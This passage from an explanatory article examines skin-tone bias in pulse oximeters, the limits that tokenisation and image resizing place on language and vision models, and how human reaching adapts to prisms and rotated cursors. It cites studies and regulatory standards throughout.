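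## Why has the pulse oximeter's known skin-tone bias been hard to correct?

Like the fruit sorters, hospitals can check a sensor by testing a few samples directly. A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures that percentage from an arterial blood sample. Researchers have documented errors related to skin pigment since at least 1987 (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*). Yet many oximeters still read higher in people with darker skin.

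### Two colours of light and a fitted curve

Most oximeters shine red and infrared light through the finger from light-emitting diodes (LEDs), as Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann (2024), in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, explain. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, while the infrared shows a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so slightly less light reaches the detector. For each colour, the device divides this pulse by the average brightness, then compares the two:

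R = (red pulse / average red) / (infrared pulse / average infrared)

Dividing by the average should cancel anything that absorbs a constant share of the light, such as bone or the skin pigment melanin. If melanin halves the red light, it halves both the pulse and the average, so R stays the same.

The device converts R to an oxygen reading with a formula such as C₁ − C₂·R. To find the two constants, manufacturers lower volunteers' blood oxygen and compare R with the oxygen level measured in arterial blood samples. Usually about 85% of the volunteers have light skin, according to *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026).

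### How melanin changes the ratio

The cancellation is exact only if each light source emits a single wavelength. *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) gives the usual width of an oximeter LED's band as roughly 20 to 50 nanometres. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths in that band, so the light that gets through contains a larger share of the longer ones.

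Suppose a red LED emits equal amounts of light at two wavelengths, and each heartbeat dims the shorter one by 2% and the longer one by 1%. The detector measures a pulse of 1.5%. If melanin lets through 40% of the shorter wavelength and 60% of the longer one, the pulse becomes 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1%, or 1.4%. If the infrared pulse is 2%, the ratio of the red pulse to the infrared pulse, R, falls from 0.75 to 0.70. A device that calculates oxygen saturation as 110 − 25R would then read 92.5% instead of 91.25% for the same blood.

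Pologe and colleagues explain that the shift matters most when oxygen is low. The shift mainly changes how strongly haemoglobin without oxygen appears to absorb red light, and blood contains more of this haemoglobin when oxygen is low. The infrared LED causes little error because absorption changes less with wavelength in the infrared.

Blaney and Fantini tested this explanation in a simulation. With LEDs 50 nanometres wide, the correct formula depended on the amount of melanin, but with ideal lasers it did not. They also cite an earlier simulation that produced a skin-tone bias without modelling the width of the LED's band, so several effects may contribute to the bias.

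### How large is the bias?

The issue drew attention again in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples in existing hospital records. According to Pologe and colleagues' summary, Black patients were more than three times as likely as White patients to have a reading of at least 92% when their true level was below 88%.

Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, reviewed 44 studies with at least 222,644 participants. In 30 of them, oximeters were more likely to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin, or in ethnic groups assumed to have it. Half of the 18 studies that recruited patients for the purpose reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone, but some of these were poor tests. The largest of these had only one participant in its dark-skin group, and another took most of its measurements at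 oxygen levels above 95%, where the bias is small.

The reviewers judged 64% of the studies to be at high risk of bias in their design. The studies measured skin tone in only 1.1% of participants and relied on ethnicity for the rest. Since skin tone varies widely within an ethnic group, the reviewers think the studies that used ethnicity may have underestimated the effect of skin tone.

In January 2026, Martin, Doidge and colleagues published a larger study with measured skin tone, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip models that NHS England had supplied to people with covid-19 at home, collecting 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. They measured the colour of each patient's hand with an instrument and converted it to an angle that falls as skin gets darker.

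At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with median dark skin (−44°) than for one with median light skin (46°). The scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. The researchers counted a case as missed if the true level was 92% or lower but the reading was above 94%. Across the five models, the share of cases missed was 7.6 to 62.2% at the dark skin tone and 1.2 to 26.9% at the light one. The difference ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points. False alarms, however, were less common in darker skin.

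All five oximeter models read too high at low oxygen levels and too low at high ones. For patients with high oxygen levels, the higher readings in darker skin could therefore be more accurate. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the bias, so the figures may differ for people at home. The study also did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

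The effect on patients' health is less clear. Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that pulse oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. They found some evidence that these patients then receive worse treatment, but not enough for a firm conclusion.

### Why one point matters

A small bias can greatly increase the number of missed cases because many readings fall close to the threshold. If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 92% and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of them will be above a threshold of 94%. If the device also reads 1 point high, about 31% will be.

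This barely changes the usual accuracy score, A_RMS, which regulators and manufacturers calculate as the square root of bias² + scatter². In the example, it rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. Martin and colleagues (2026) likewise found no clear and consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones, even though missed cases differed severalfold.

### Why subtracting the average is not enough

Subtracting each group's average offset would not remove random error, which may also differ between groups. In Parr and colleagues' review, readings averaged 1.16 percentage points too high for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. Benner and colleagues used these pooled estimates, assuming normally distributed errors, to calculate that when the oximeter reads 94%, the chance that the true level is below 88% is 14% for a Black patient and 7% for a White patient.

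By the same formula, removing both average offsets would lower these chances to about 9% and 6%. Roughly half the gap would remain because the scatter would still differ.

Benner and colleagues suggest that the extra scatter arises because melanin is unevenly distributed, so a slight movement of the clip changes how much melanin the light passes through. Some of the scatter may also be bias that varies between patients within the group. Subtracting an average cannot remove that variation, as with the sensor whose offset depended on a hidden condition, but measuring each patient's pigmentation could.

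The evidence for greater scatter is mixed. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena and colleagues, 2022) found more bias and more scatter in Black patients at US veterans' hospitals. But in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of 1,061 children, the standard deviation was 5.0 points in both groups. Oximeters still missed low oxygen more often in Black children (9.6% compared with 5.8%).

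The 2026 NHS study gives more direct evidence that an offset correction would not be enough. Discrimination, the ranking measure that Luijken and colleagues used for medical risk models, tended to fall as skin got darker. Subtracting a constant from the readings at a given skin tone does not change their ranking, so it cannot restore discrimination.

Changing the alarm threshold for a group whose readings vary more can only exchange missed cases for false alarms. Suppose patients with low oxygen have a true level of 90%, other patients have 96%, and an alarm sounds at readings below 93%. If one group's readings have no bias and a standard deviation of 2 points, the oximeter misses 6.7% of low cases and gives false alarms for 6.7% of the others. If another group's readings are also unbiased but have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, both rates are 11.5%. Raising that group's threshold to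 93.75% reduces missed cases to 6.7% but increases false alarms to 18.4%. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary oxygen treatment.

### What a correction has to measure

Some researchers have proposed different target readings by race. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites work by Jubran and Tobin in which a reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, but a reading of 95% was needed in Black patients. However, melanin causes the error, and race is a poor predictor of how much melanin a patient has. A light-skinned Black patient would get too large a correction, and a dark-skinned patient from another group might get none.

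Skin pigmentation is hard to measure. The 2024 review reports that the Fitzpatrick scale, a common way of classifying skin, does not give valid results for 40 to 60% of people. Instruments are more objective, but Martin and colleagues measured the back of the hand, which may differ from the fingertip. Pologe and colleagues add that in people with dark skin, the finger is often much darker just behind the fingernail than under it, so the amount of melanin in the light's path depends on the size of the finger and how far it goes into the clip.

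Even a perfect measurement of skin pigment would not give one correction for all oximeters, because the bias also depends on the oximeter model and on the true oxygen level, which is unknown.

### Corrections in software

Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models evaluated through reflective pulsatile Monte Carlo*, added melanin to the conversion formula. They simulated light passing through six layers of skin at 43 melanin levels and 11 oxygen levels, then fitted

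oxygen = −0.0462·R² + (−0.2795 − 5.4755·m²)·R + 1.1026

where m is the fraction of the skin's outer layer that consists of melanin. A formula fitted only to the lightest skin had a maximum error of 46.67%. The new formula reduced this to 3.21%.

That result is a best case, because Chan and colleagues fitted and scored the formula on the same simulated data. The simulated bias is also much larger than the bias in patients. When R is 0.5, the formula gives 95% oxygen saturation for the lightest skin and 84% when m is 0.2. Engineers would have to refit the formula to measurements from a real device.

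Chan and colleagues say the melanin estimate must be accurate to within 5%. With R still at 0.5, entering 0.21 instead of 0.2, a 5% error, lowers the result by 1.1 points, about the same as the average bias in the NHS study. Chan and colleagues also describe an earlier correction based on measured skin colour, which reduced the bias for darker skin but increased errors for other skin tones.

Blaney and Fantini tried a physics-based correction. Their program calculated which wavelengths would reach the detector through a given amount of melanin and adjusted the haemoglobin absorption values to match. This more than halved the error in their simulation. The remaining error was probably there because the distance light travels through tissue also depends on wavelength, and researchers don't know that relationship well for real tissue. The method also needs a separate measurement of skin tone.

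A pulse oximeter that used more wavelengths could also estimate skin pigment. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, Ferrari, Quaresima and Scholkmann (2022) note that meters for measuring bilirubin through a newborn's skin already correct for melanin this way. They urge manufacturers to replace two-wavelength oximeters with similar systems.

Manufacturers have begun selling their own remedies. 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*, a company announcement from June 2026, describes a processor that uses characteristics of the patient's signal and the sensor to calculate oxygen levels more consistently across skin tones. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

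### Changing the light source

Lasers avoid the need to measure pigment because they emit such a narrow band of wavelengths that melanin cannot noticeably shift it. Pologe and colleagues first tested this with an artificial finger and a slide coated in nail polish, which shifted the centre of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. The polish made an LED oximeter read too high at low oxygen levels but had no effect on a laser prototype.

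They then lowered the blood oxygen of 18 volunteers, nine with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. The table gives each device's average error and its scatter around a fitted line, in percentage points.

| Device | Average error, dark skin | Average error, light skin | Scatter, dark skin | Scatter, light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 2.28 | 2.38 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 3.25 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
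| Laser prototypes | 0.26 | −0.01 | 1.59 | 2.08 |

Average error differed between the groups by 0.8 and 2.2 points for the two LED devices and by about 0.3 points for the lasers. Neither LED device gave more scattered readings on dark skin, which is further reason to doubt that all oximeters are less precise there. The study was small, and four of its five authors worked for the company that owns the prototypes.

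Benner and colleagues estimated how lasers might perform in hospitals. They plotted the pooled errors for Black and White patients against typical melanin levels from another study and extended the line to zero melanin, which gave an average error of −0.27 points and a standard deviation of 3.1. They calculated that the risk of missed low oxygen would fall to 0.9% for both groups, from 5.4% for Black patients and 2.6% for White patients.

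These figures are speculative. The line has only two points, the melanin measurements came from different people, and the method assumes that melanin alone explains the difference between the groups. But the direction is plausible, since everyone has some melanin and an oximeter unaffected by it should help people of all skin tones.

Lasers would not remove every effect of pigment, because dark skin would still let less light through, leaving a weaker signal relative to the noise. Manufacturers would also have to ensure that the beam does not overheat the skin. Benner and colleagues think manufacturers may not switch to lasers unless regulators require it.

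### What regulators require

Testing rules have mostly relied on A_RMS and small samples. Martin and colleagues (2026) report that the 2017 ISO standard required only ten participants and set no conditions on skin tone, but Pologe and colleagues say at least two of the ten had to have dark skin. Either way, ten people were too few to measure a one-point gap reliably.

On 10 April 2026, ISO replaced that edition with *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). Pologe and colleagues report that a 2025 draft required at least 24 participants, including six from the three darkest categories of a ten-step skin-tone scale and six from the three lightest. UK regulators expect manufacturers to follow the ISO standard but do not require it.

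The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on pulse oximeters in January 2025, but the draft will replace the 2013 guidance only once it is final (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). In October 2026, the agency listed finalizing the draft among its second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The draft recommends taking 20 to 24 paired measurements from each of at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter of the participants from each of three skin-tone groups. It also recommends limiting how much the bias may vary with skin tone. For the oxygen levels in the NHS study, it would accept a difference of 1.5 points across 100° of the skin-colour angle. Martin and colleagues object that this is near the top of the range they observed, so a device could pass and still miss many more cases of low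 oxygen in people with dark skin.

A_RMS remains prominent in marketing. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an A_RMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This is a good score, but an oximeter that read 0.75 points high in one group and 0.75 points low in another, with a scatter of 1.4 points, would also score 1.6% in both groups.

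Recruiting more volunteers with dark skin makes an accuracy gap between skin tones easier to detect but doesn't remove its cause. Benner and colleagues note that an LED oximeter calibrated mainly on people with dark skin would read too low in people with light skin and give them more false alarms.

### Scores and models that use the readings

The bias can carry over into anything calculated from the readings. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reported on a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Of the breathing events detected from airflow, scoring based on oxygen readings identified roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in White participants. This could make Black participants' sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, appear milder than it is.

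The oximeter's bias grows as oxygen falls, which could explain this if the score counts drops in oxygen, as sleep scores commonly do. A device that reads 0.5 points high at 96% and 1.5 points high at 92% records a 4-point drop as 3 points, which may be too small to count. A constant offset would not have this effect, because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from another.

A trained clinical model can inherit the bias through its inputs, its labels or both. If its labels come from oximeter readings, for example by marking patients as low on oxygen when the reading is 92% or less, it will underestimate how often dark-skinned patients have low oxygen. Retraining on more records labeled this way would reproduce the error.

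A model trained with labels from arterial blood could learn the average correction if its inputs included measured skin tone and the type of oximeter. It still could not recover information lost to random error. Doctors tend to take arterial samples from sicker patients, so a correction learned from hospital records may not work for people at home. Researchers would need to compare missed cases and false alarms across measured skin tones, using blood samples as the reference, to find out whether retraining had helped.

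A model that had learned to correct readings from LED oximeters would need refitting if its hospital switched to laser ones, just as the model in the thermometer example did when its thermometer was repaired.

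## Do language and vision models overcome the distortions in their own inputs?

Software converts every text or picture into another form before a language or vision model receives it. This input stage acts as the model's sensor, as the clip on a patient's finger does for a clinical model that uses oxygen readings. Text becomes numbered chunks, which software can turn back into exactly the same letters. Pictures are often shrunk, and software can't restore the fine detail they lose.

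### Why letters are hard to count

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the usual split of "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry". A tokeniser replaces each piece with an ID number, so the model might receive 302, 1831 and 19772. The number 19772 doesn't indicate that "berry" contains two Rs.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes a decoding function that converts tokens back into characters, so the split loses no information. Anyone with the tokeniser's table can look up the three pieces, count 0, 1 and 2 Rs, and add them to get 3. A model could also learn the table's spelling for each token.

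Ordinary text gives a language model little help in learning how words are spelled. Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues point out in *The Strawberry Problem* (2025) that people rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. A recipe for strawberry jam, for example, doesn't mention that "strawberry" has three Rs. Although a word fully determines its spelling, the text around it has almost no mutual information with that spelling.

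Cosma and colleagues trained small models on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which required knowledge of letters, such as reversing a word or deleting every R. None involved counting. The words were random strings of 4, 6 or 8 letters, so meaning could not help. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger.

The researchers also added a small input module that supplies each token's letters alongside the token. The table shows how many training steps models took to begin succeeding at the letter tasks with four-letter words.

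| Vocabulary size | Parameters in main model | Steps with tokens only | Steps with letters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

With the smaller vocabulary, adding a module of 1 million parameters helped the smallest model about as much as making it 15 times larger.

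Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with a theory from the study of networks. Training gradually links tokens to their letters, and the model generalises once enough links exist. The theory predicts that the number of steps grows with the square root of vocabulary size times letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the steps by 1.41, and the table shows factors of 1.44 and 1.36 for the two larger token-only models.

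When the researchers switched to Wikipedia sentences and the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the token-only model never learned the letters. But that model was tiny compared with commercial ones, and large models do learn some spelling. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) traces this knowledge partly to the rules by which tokenisers merge letters into tokens and partly to links between the forms of words and their meanings.

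### Is tokenisation the only obstacle?

A model that can spell a word may still miscount its letters. In an example from *State Stream Transformer*, an ordinary language model correctly spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then counted two Rs. The letters were already in its own output, so the remaining error was in the counting.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) looked for the same distinction on a larger scale. They drew on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and asked seven models to count letters or give their positions. GPT-4o did best, scoring 89% on counting a given letter but only 63% on finding its last position. The seven models averaged 77% and 32% on these two tasks.

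On the counting task, accuracy fell as the true count rose (average correlation −0.31) but was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (−0.05). When models had to find a letter's first position, accuracy tended to be lower when the token containing the letter was longer (−0.23). Long tokens seem to interfere more with locating a letter than with counting it.

Uzan and Pinter present this as a middle position between researchers who consider tokenisation crucial and those who consider it insignificant. However, all seven models used the same general kind of tokenisation, so comparing each model's performance on different words can't show how well a similar model would count letters if it received them directly.

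Later models answer the strawberry question correctly, but that answer alone is weak evidence that they can count letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failed on slight variations of the question in November 2025. An extra R in the word and a distracting parenthesis made Gemini fail. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The failures were hand-picked from a few attempts, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

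### Changing the input, or counting with code

A byte-level model receives text one character or part of a character at a time, so its input contains the letters. But this makes the input longer. "Strawberry" takes ten bytes but only three tokens, and a standard transformer compares every position with the others, so that step takes about eleven times as much work. Cosma and colleagues add that such models learn more slowly and need more data. *Bolmo* (2025) instead creates a byte-level model by converting an existing model.

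*StochasTok* keeps tokens but varies how the tokeniser splits the same text during training. "Berry" might be a single token in one sentence and split into "ber" and "ry" in another, which gives the model evidence about what the token contains. Models trained this way learned spelling-level detail that standard tokenisation had not taught them. *StochasTok* also argues that character-level alternatives need considerably more computation and bring inconsistent improvements.

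Running code avoids the problem in another way. When a model writes a line of Python to count the letters in "strawberry", software turns the tokens back into letters before the program runs, so the program counts the actual letters. The model only has to copy the word and write a correct instruction.

Even writing code to manipulate text can take training. *StringLLM* (2024) tested three open models that solved text-manipulation problems this way. Fine-tuning raised their average accuracy by 39 to 57 points. One of them, Gemma-2-9b, went from 14% to 68% on random strings. Average scores on three general tests changed by less than 1.5 points, so the training had little effect on the models' other abilities.

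### What resizing removes

Vision-language models usually begin with an image encoder that accepts pictures of a fixed size. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), an early study of these models' visual failures, that size ranges from 224 to 384 pixels on each side, depending on the encoder.

Suppose software shrinks a scanned page from 2,240 pixels on each side to 224 by replacing every block of 10 by 10 pixels with its average. A white block with a black line 2 pixels wide down its left edge becomes a single pixel that is 80% white. So does a block with the line down its right edge, or one that is light grey throughout. A model may be able to guess which it was from neighbouring blocks and experience with other pages, but by the data processing inequality, no amount of training can recover the difference from the small image alone. Larger features survive, so a headline 300 pixels tall is still 30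 pixels tall.

The encoder then cuts the small image into patches. If each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Cutting only rearranges the pixels, but the encoder then converts the patches into lists of numbers, and what those lists preserve depends on the encoder's training.

A cropping tool can get around the resizing. If the model requests a 224-pixel square from the original page, that square reaches the encoder with every pixel intact, which gives the model new information about the page. Cropping won't help if the original file has already lost the detail. The model also has to choose where to crop, and the detail it needs may be invisible in the resized page. Covering the whole page instead would take 100 crops.

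### The tests of 2024

*Eyes Wide Shut?* looked for errors that arise in the encoder. It compared CLIP, the encoder in most open vision-language models at the time, with DINOv2, which learned from images without text. The researchers searched for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically (similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the encodings point in the same direction) but DINOv2 encoded differently (similarity below 0.6).

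The MMVP test consists of 300 simple questions about these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would give 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. The pairs were chosen because CLIP handles them badly, so these scores don't show how often the models fail on ordinary pictures.

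The researchers then sorted the difficulties into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-style encoders with up to 5 billion parameters. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two types. Higher resolution made little difference. OpenAI's encoder improved from 19.3% to 20.0% when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, and two other encoders got slightly worse with larger inputs. Low resolution was therefore not the main cause of these errors. Changing the input stage to supply DINOv2's features alongside CLIP's did improve the full model's answers.

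*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested models on images of plain shapes. The seven tasks, called BlindTest, included counting line intersections and judging whether two circles overlap. Four leading commercial models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78%. Changing the image size made little difference on most tasks, but moving the shapes apart often brought accuracy close to 100%.

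Some wrong answers came from expectation. When Gemini 1.5 miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because five overlapping circles form the Olympic logo. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash designed to reason before answering did no better than the ordinary version, scoring 71.6% against 72.8%.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also checked whether the encoders had kept the information the tasks required. For two of the tasks and two small open models, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that receive only the encoder's output. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate, so the encoders had kept the necessary information, but the full models still answered badly.

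### Detail that the encoder keeps but the model does not use

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison across six tasks. The study connected each of four encoders to the same language model, leaving the encoders unchanged, and compared the full model's answers with answers computed directly from the encoder's output. For matching tasks, for example, the direct method picked the point whose features were most similar to those of the reference point. The table gives the results for DINOv2, including a test in which the full model received a blank image.

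| Task | Direct from encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

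On several tasks the full model did no better with the picture than without it. The direct method has an advantage because its designers built in a procedure for each task, while the full model has to work out what to do from the question. Fu and colleagues tested whether this explained the full model's results by training short prompt prefixes on 1,000 examples of each task, and accuracy improved only slightly.

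They also found that most of the useful information was still present deep inside the language model. They fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model separately, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time, and changing the language model usually helped most. Training can therefore correct this kind of error, because it arises after the input stage.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a model's internal representation of a picture supports the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. The study tested two open models, each with 7 billion parameters, on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. Using a probe, it found evidence for the right answer in the internal representation in 84.4% of errors by LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% of errors by Qwen2.5-VL.

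A probe can be wrong too, so they calculated a lower limit on the share of errors in which the model had the evidence but didn't use it. To do this, they ran the probe again after making the relevant object harder to see, for example by blurring it. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20% of errors, and in 80% of the same cases after blurring. If it is at least as likely to find nothing when the evidence is absent as when the object is blurred, then at most 20/80, or 25%, of the errors lack the evidence, and at least 75% are failures to use it. The actual lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

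These shares apply to visible properties of marked objects in everyday photographs and could be very different for tiny text in a shrunken document. Veikherman and colleagues also increased the models' attention to the relevant object, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

The 2024 finding that CLIP's weaknesses reappear in full models need not contradict this. Two encodings with a similarity of 0.95 still differ slightly, and a probe trained for one question may detect that difference even if a language model trained for general use does not. Language models can also make up for some weaknesses in an encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) reduced the encoder's ability to combine information from different parts of a picture and found that the language model largely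 recovered the lost performance.

### Ways to make the detail count

If a model has the relevant information but does not use it, a fix does not have to add more. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models missed hidden content in full-size pictures but recognised it after software shrank them. Shrinking removed background detail that had dominated the models' attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in several families of models without further training by highlighting the relevant regions as the models answered.

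Other gains came from training alone. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do much better on things that have names than on things that don't, even when their internal features are sufficient for both. Teaching the models invented names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. The names help a model match shapes, but they may do little to help it distinguish two shapes that share a name and differ in a small detail.

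*DepthLM* fine-tuned vision-language models to estimate distances in metres and matched the accuracy of specialised vision models without changing the architecture. One obstacle was that an image alone may not determine distance, because an object looks the same size at 2 metres through one lens as at 4 metres through a lens with twice the focal length. To address this, *DepthLM* used the camera's parameters to adjust the training images. Some of the improvement therefore depended on calibration information as well as on more training.

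### How well do the strongest models do now?

Scores on basic visual tests rose during 2026, although they come from different tests. On *BabyVision*, a set of 388 items that require little language, adults average 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Results varied widely by task. Gemini traced lines through intersections correctly 83.3% of the time, while most other models scored zero. No model exceeded 20.5% at counting blocks in three dimensions.

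Fu and colleagues took four of their six tasks from the BLINK collection. On BLINK, Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4% and GPT-5 at 66.5% in January. By November, Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Neon at 92.9% and both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.3%, all at low reasoning effort. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026), which averages five tasks including counting and reading text, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first at 89.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 third at 86.5%.

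Roboflow's tests differ from MMVP and BlindTest, so comparing the new scores with those from 2024 would not measure progress. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a BlindTest ranking from April 2026, covers only small models. The top model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, scored 61.9%, lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored two years earlier.

The rankings also list accuracy, cost and response time, which aren't enough to tell how much of the high scores comes from more training, a better encoder, higher resolution or built-in cropping. Longer reasoning accounts for little of Gemini 4 Neon's result, since high effort raised its score only from 92.9% to 94.0%. To identify the other causes, a developer would have to test the same model while changing its image size, encoder and tools one at a time.

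A high average score can also hide a model's tendency to give the answer it has learned to expect, as Gemini 1.5 did with its five circles. *SABRE* (August 2026) tested six leading models on 600 automatically generated images designed to expose this weakness. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3%, although it had scored between 60.3% and 90.0% on five older tests of the same kind. The new images were meant to be difficult, so 22.3% is not its usual accuracy.

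## Do people's senses recalibrate, and why does adaptation stop short?

People also have to adjust to distorted input, such as when new glasses make objects look slightly out of place. Scientists have studied this adjustment since the 19th century by deliberately distorting people's vision. Most of these distortions should be easy to correct because they are reversible and constant, and people can detect them whenever they miss a target. A linear model fitted to the same attempts would learn the whole correction. People start to adapt within minutes, but the unconscious part of their adaptation usually stops well short of a full correction, even when they know exactly what the distortion is.

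### Prisms and inverting lenses

The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz introduced the classic test, in which a person points at a target while looking through prisms that shift the view sideways. If the prisms shift everything to the right, the person at first points too far right. After about ten attempts, most people hit the target. When they take the prisms off, they miss to the left, an error called an aftereffect.

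The aftereffect shows that part of the correction is outside people's control. People who notice that they are pointing too far right can aim left on purpose, but they can stop doing so as soon as the prisms come off. In the aftereffect, they still miss while trying to point straight at the target. The model that kept subtracting 3 degrees after a technician repaired its thermometer was also correcting for an error that no longer existed.

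In the 1890s the American psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and in 1931 Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler began similar experiments with mirrors. People can learn to move about in such goggles, but the world may still look upside down to them. They may only have learned to lower a hand to reach something that looks high. An aftereffect could also come from a change in how people move, in where they feel their hand to be, or in what they see. To find out which has changed, researchers have to measure perception separately from movement.

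### Adapted movement and changed perception

Most laboratories now use a screen instead of prisms. The person's hand moves out of sight beneath the screen, and a cursor shows where it is. The computer then rotates the cursor's path around the starting point. With a 30° rotation, the cursor moves 30° to one side when the hand moves straight ahead, so the person has to aim 30° to the other side to hit a target straight ahead.

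Ruttle, Cressman and colleagues (2016), in *Time Course of Reach Adaptation and Proprioceptive Recalibration during Visuomotor Learning*, used this method to test hand movement and felt hand position in 41 people. Between short blocks of practice, participants reached for the targets without a cursor, which measured the aftereffect. A robot also moved each participant's hidden right hand, and the participant pointed with the left hand to where the right one seemed to be. The table shows the changes on the first day, when the rotation was 30°.

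| Measure | After the first block | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of reaches with the cursor | 10° | 29.4° |
| Direction of reaches without the cursor (aftereffect) | 10.5° | 14.5° |
| Felt position of the hand | 5.2° | 5.5° |

By the end, people corrected for nearly the whole rotation when they could see the cursor, but for only about half of it when they couldn't. The felt position of the hand shifted much less, by about 15% of the rotation when averaged over two days of testing. The same laboratory had found shifts of 15 to 20% in earlier studies. If a hand feels 5.5° out of place, a 5.5° correction should make it feel right again, so the changed feeling seems to account for little more than a third of the aftereffect.

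Vision changes even less. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that rotations of 15° and 30° both move the felt position of the hand by about 5° towards the cursor, while the cursor's apparent position moves by only about 1° towards the hand.

These changes don't last long after a single session. When participants in Ruttle and colleagues' study returned a week later, their reaches without a cursor were off by less than 1°, and the shift in felt position had also disappeared. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, 46% of the aftereffect and 72% of the shift in felt position remained after 24 hours.

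### Recalibration between senses

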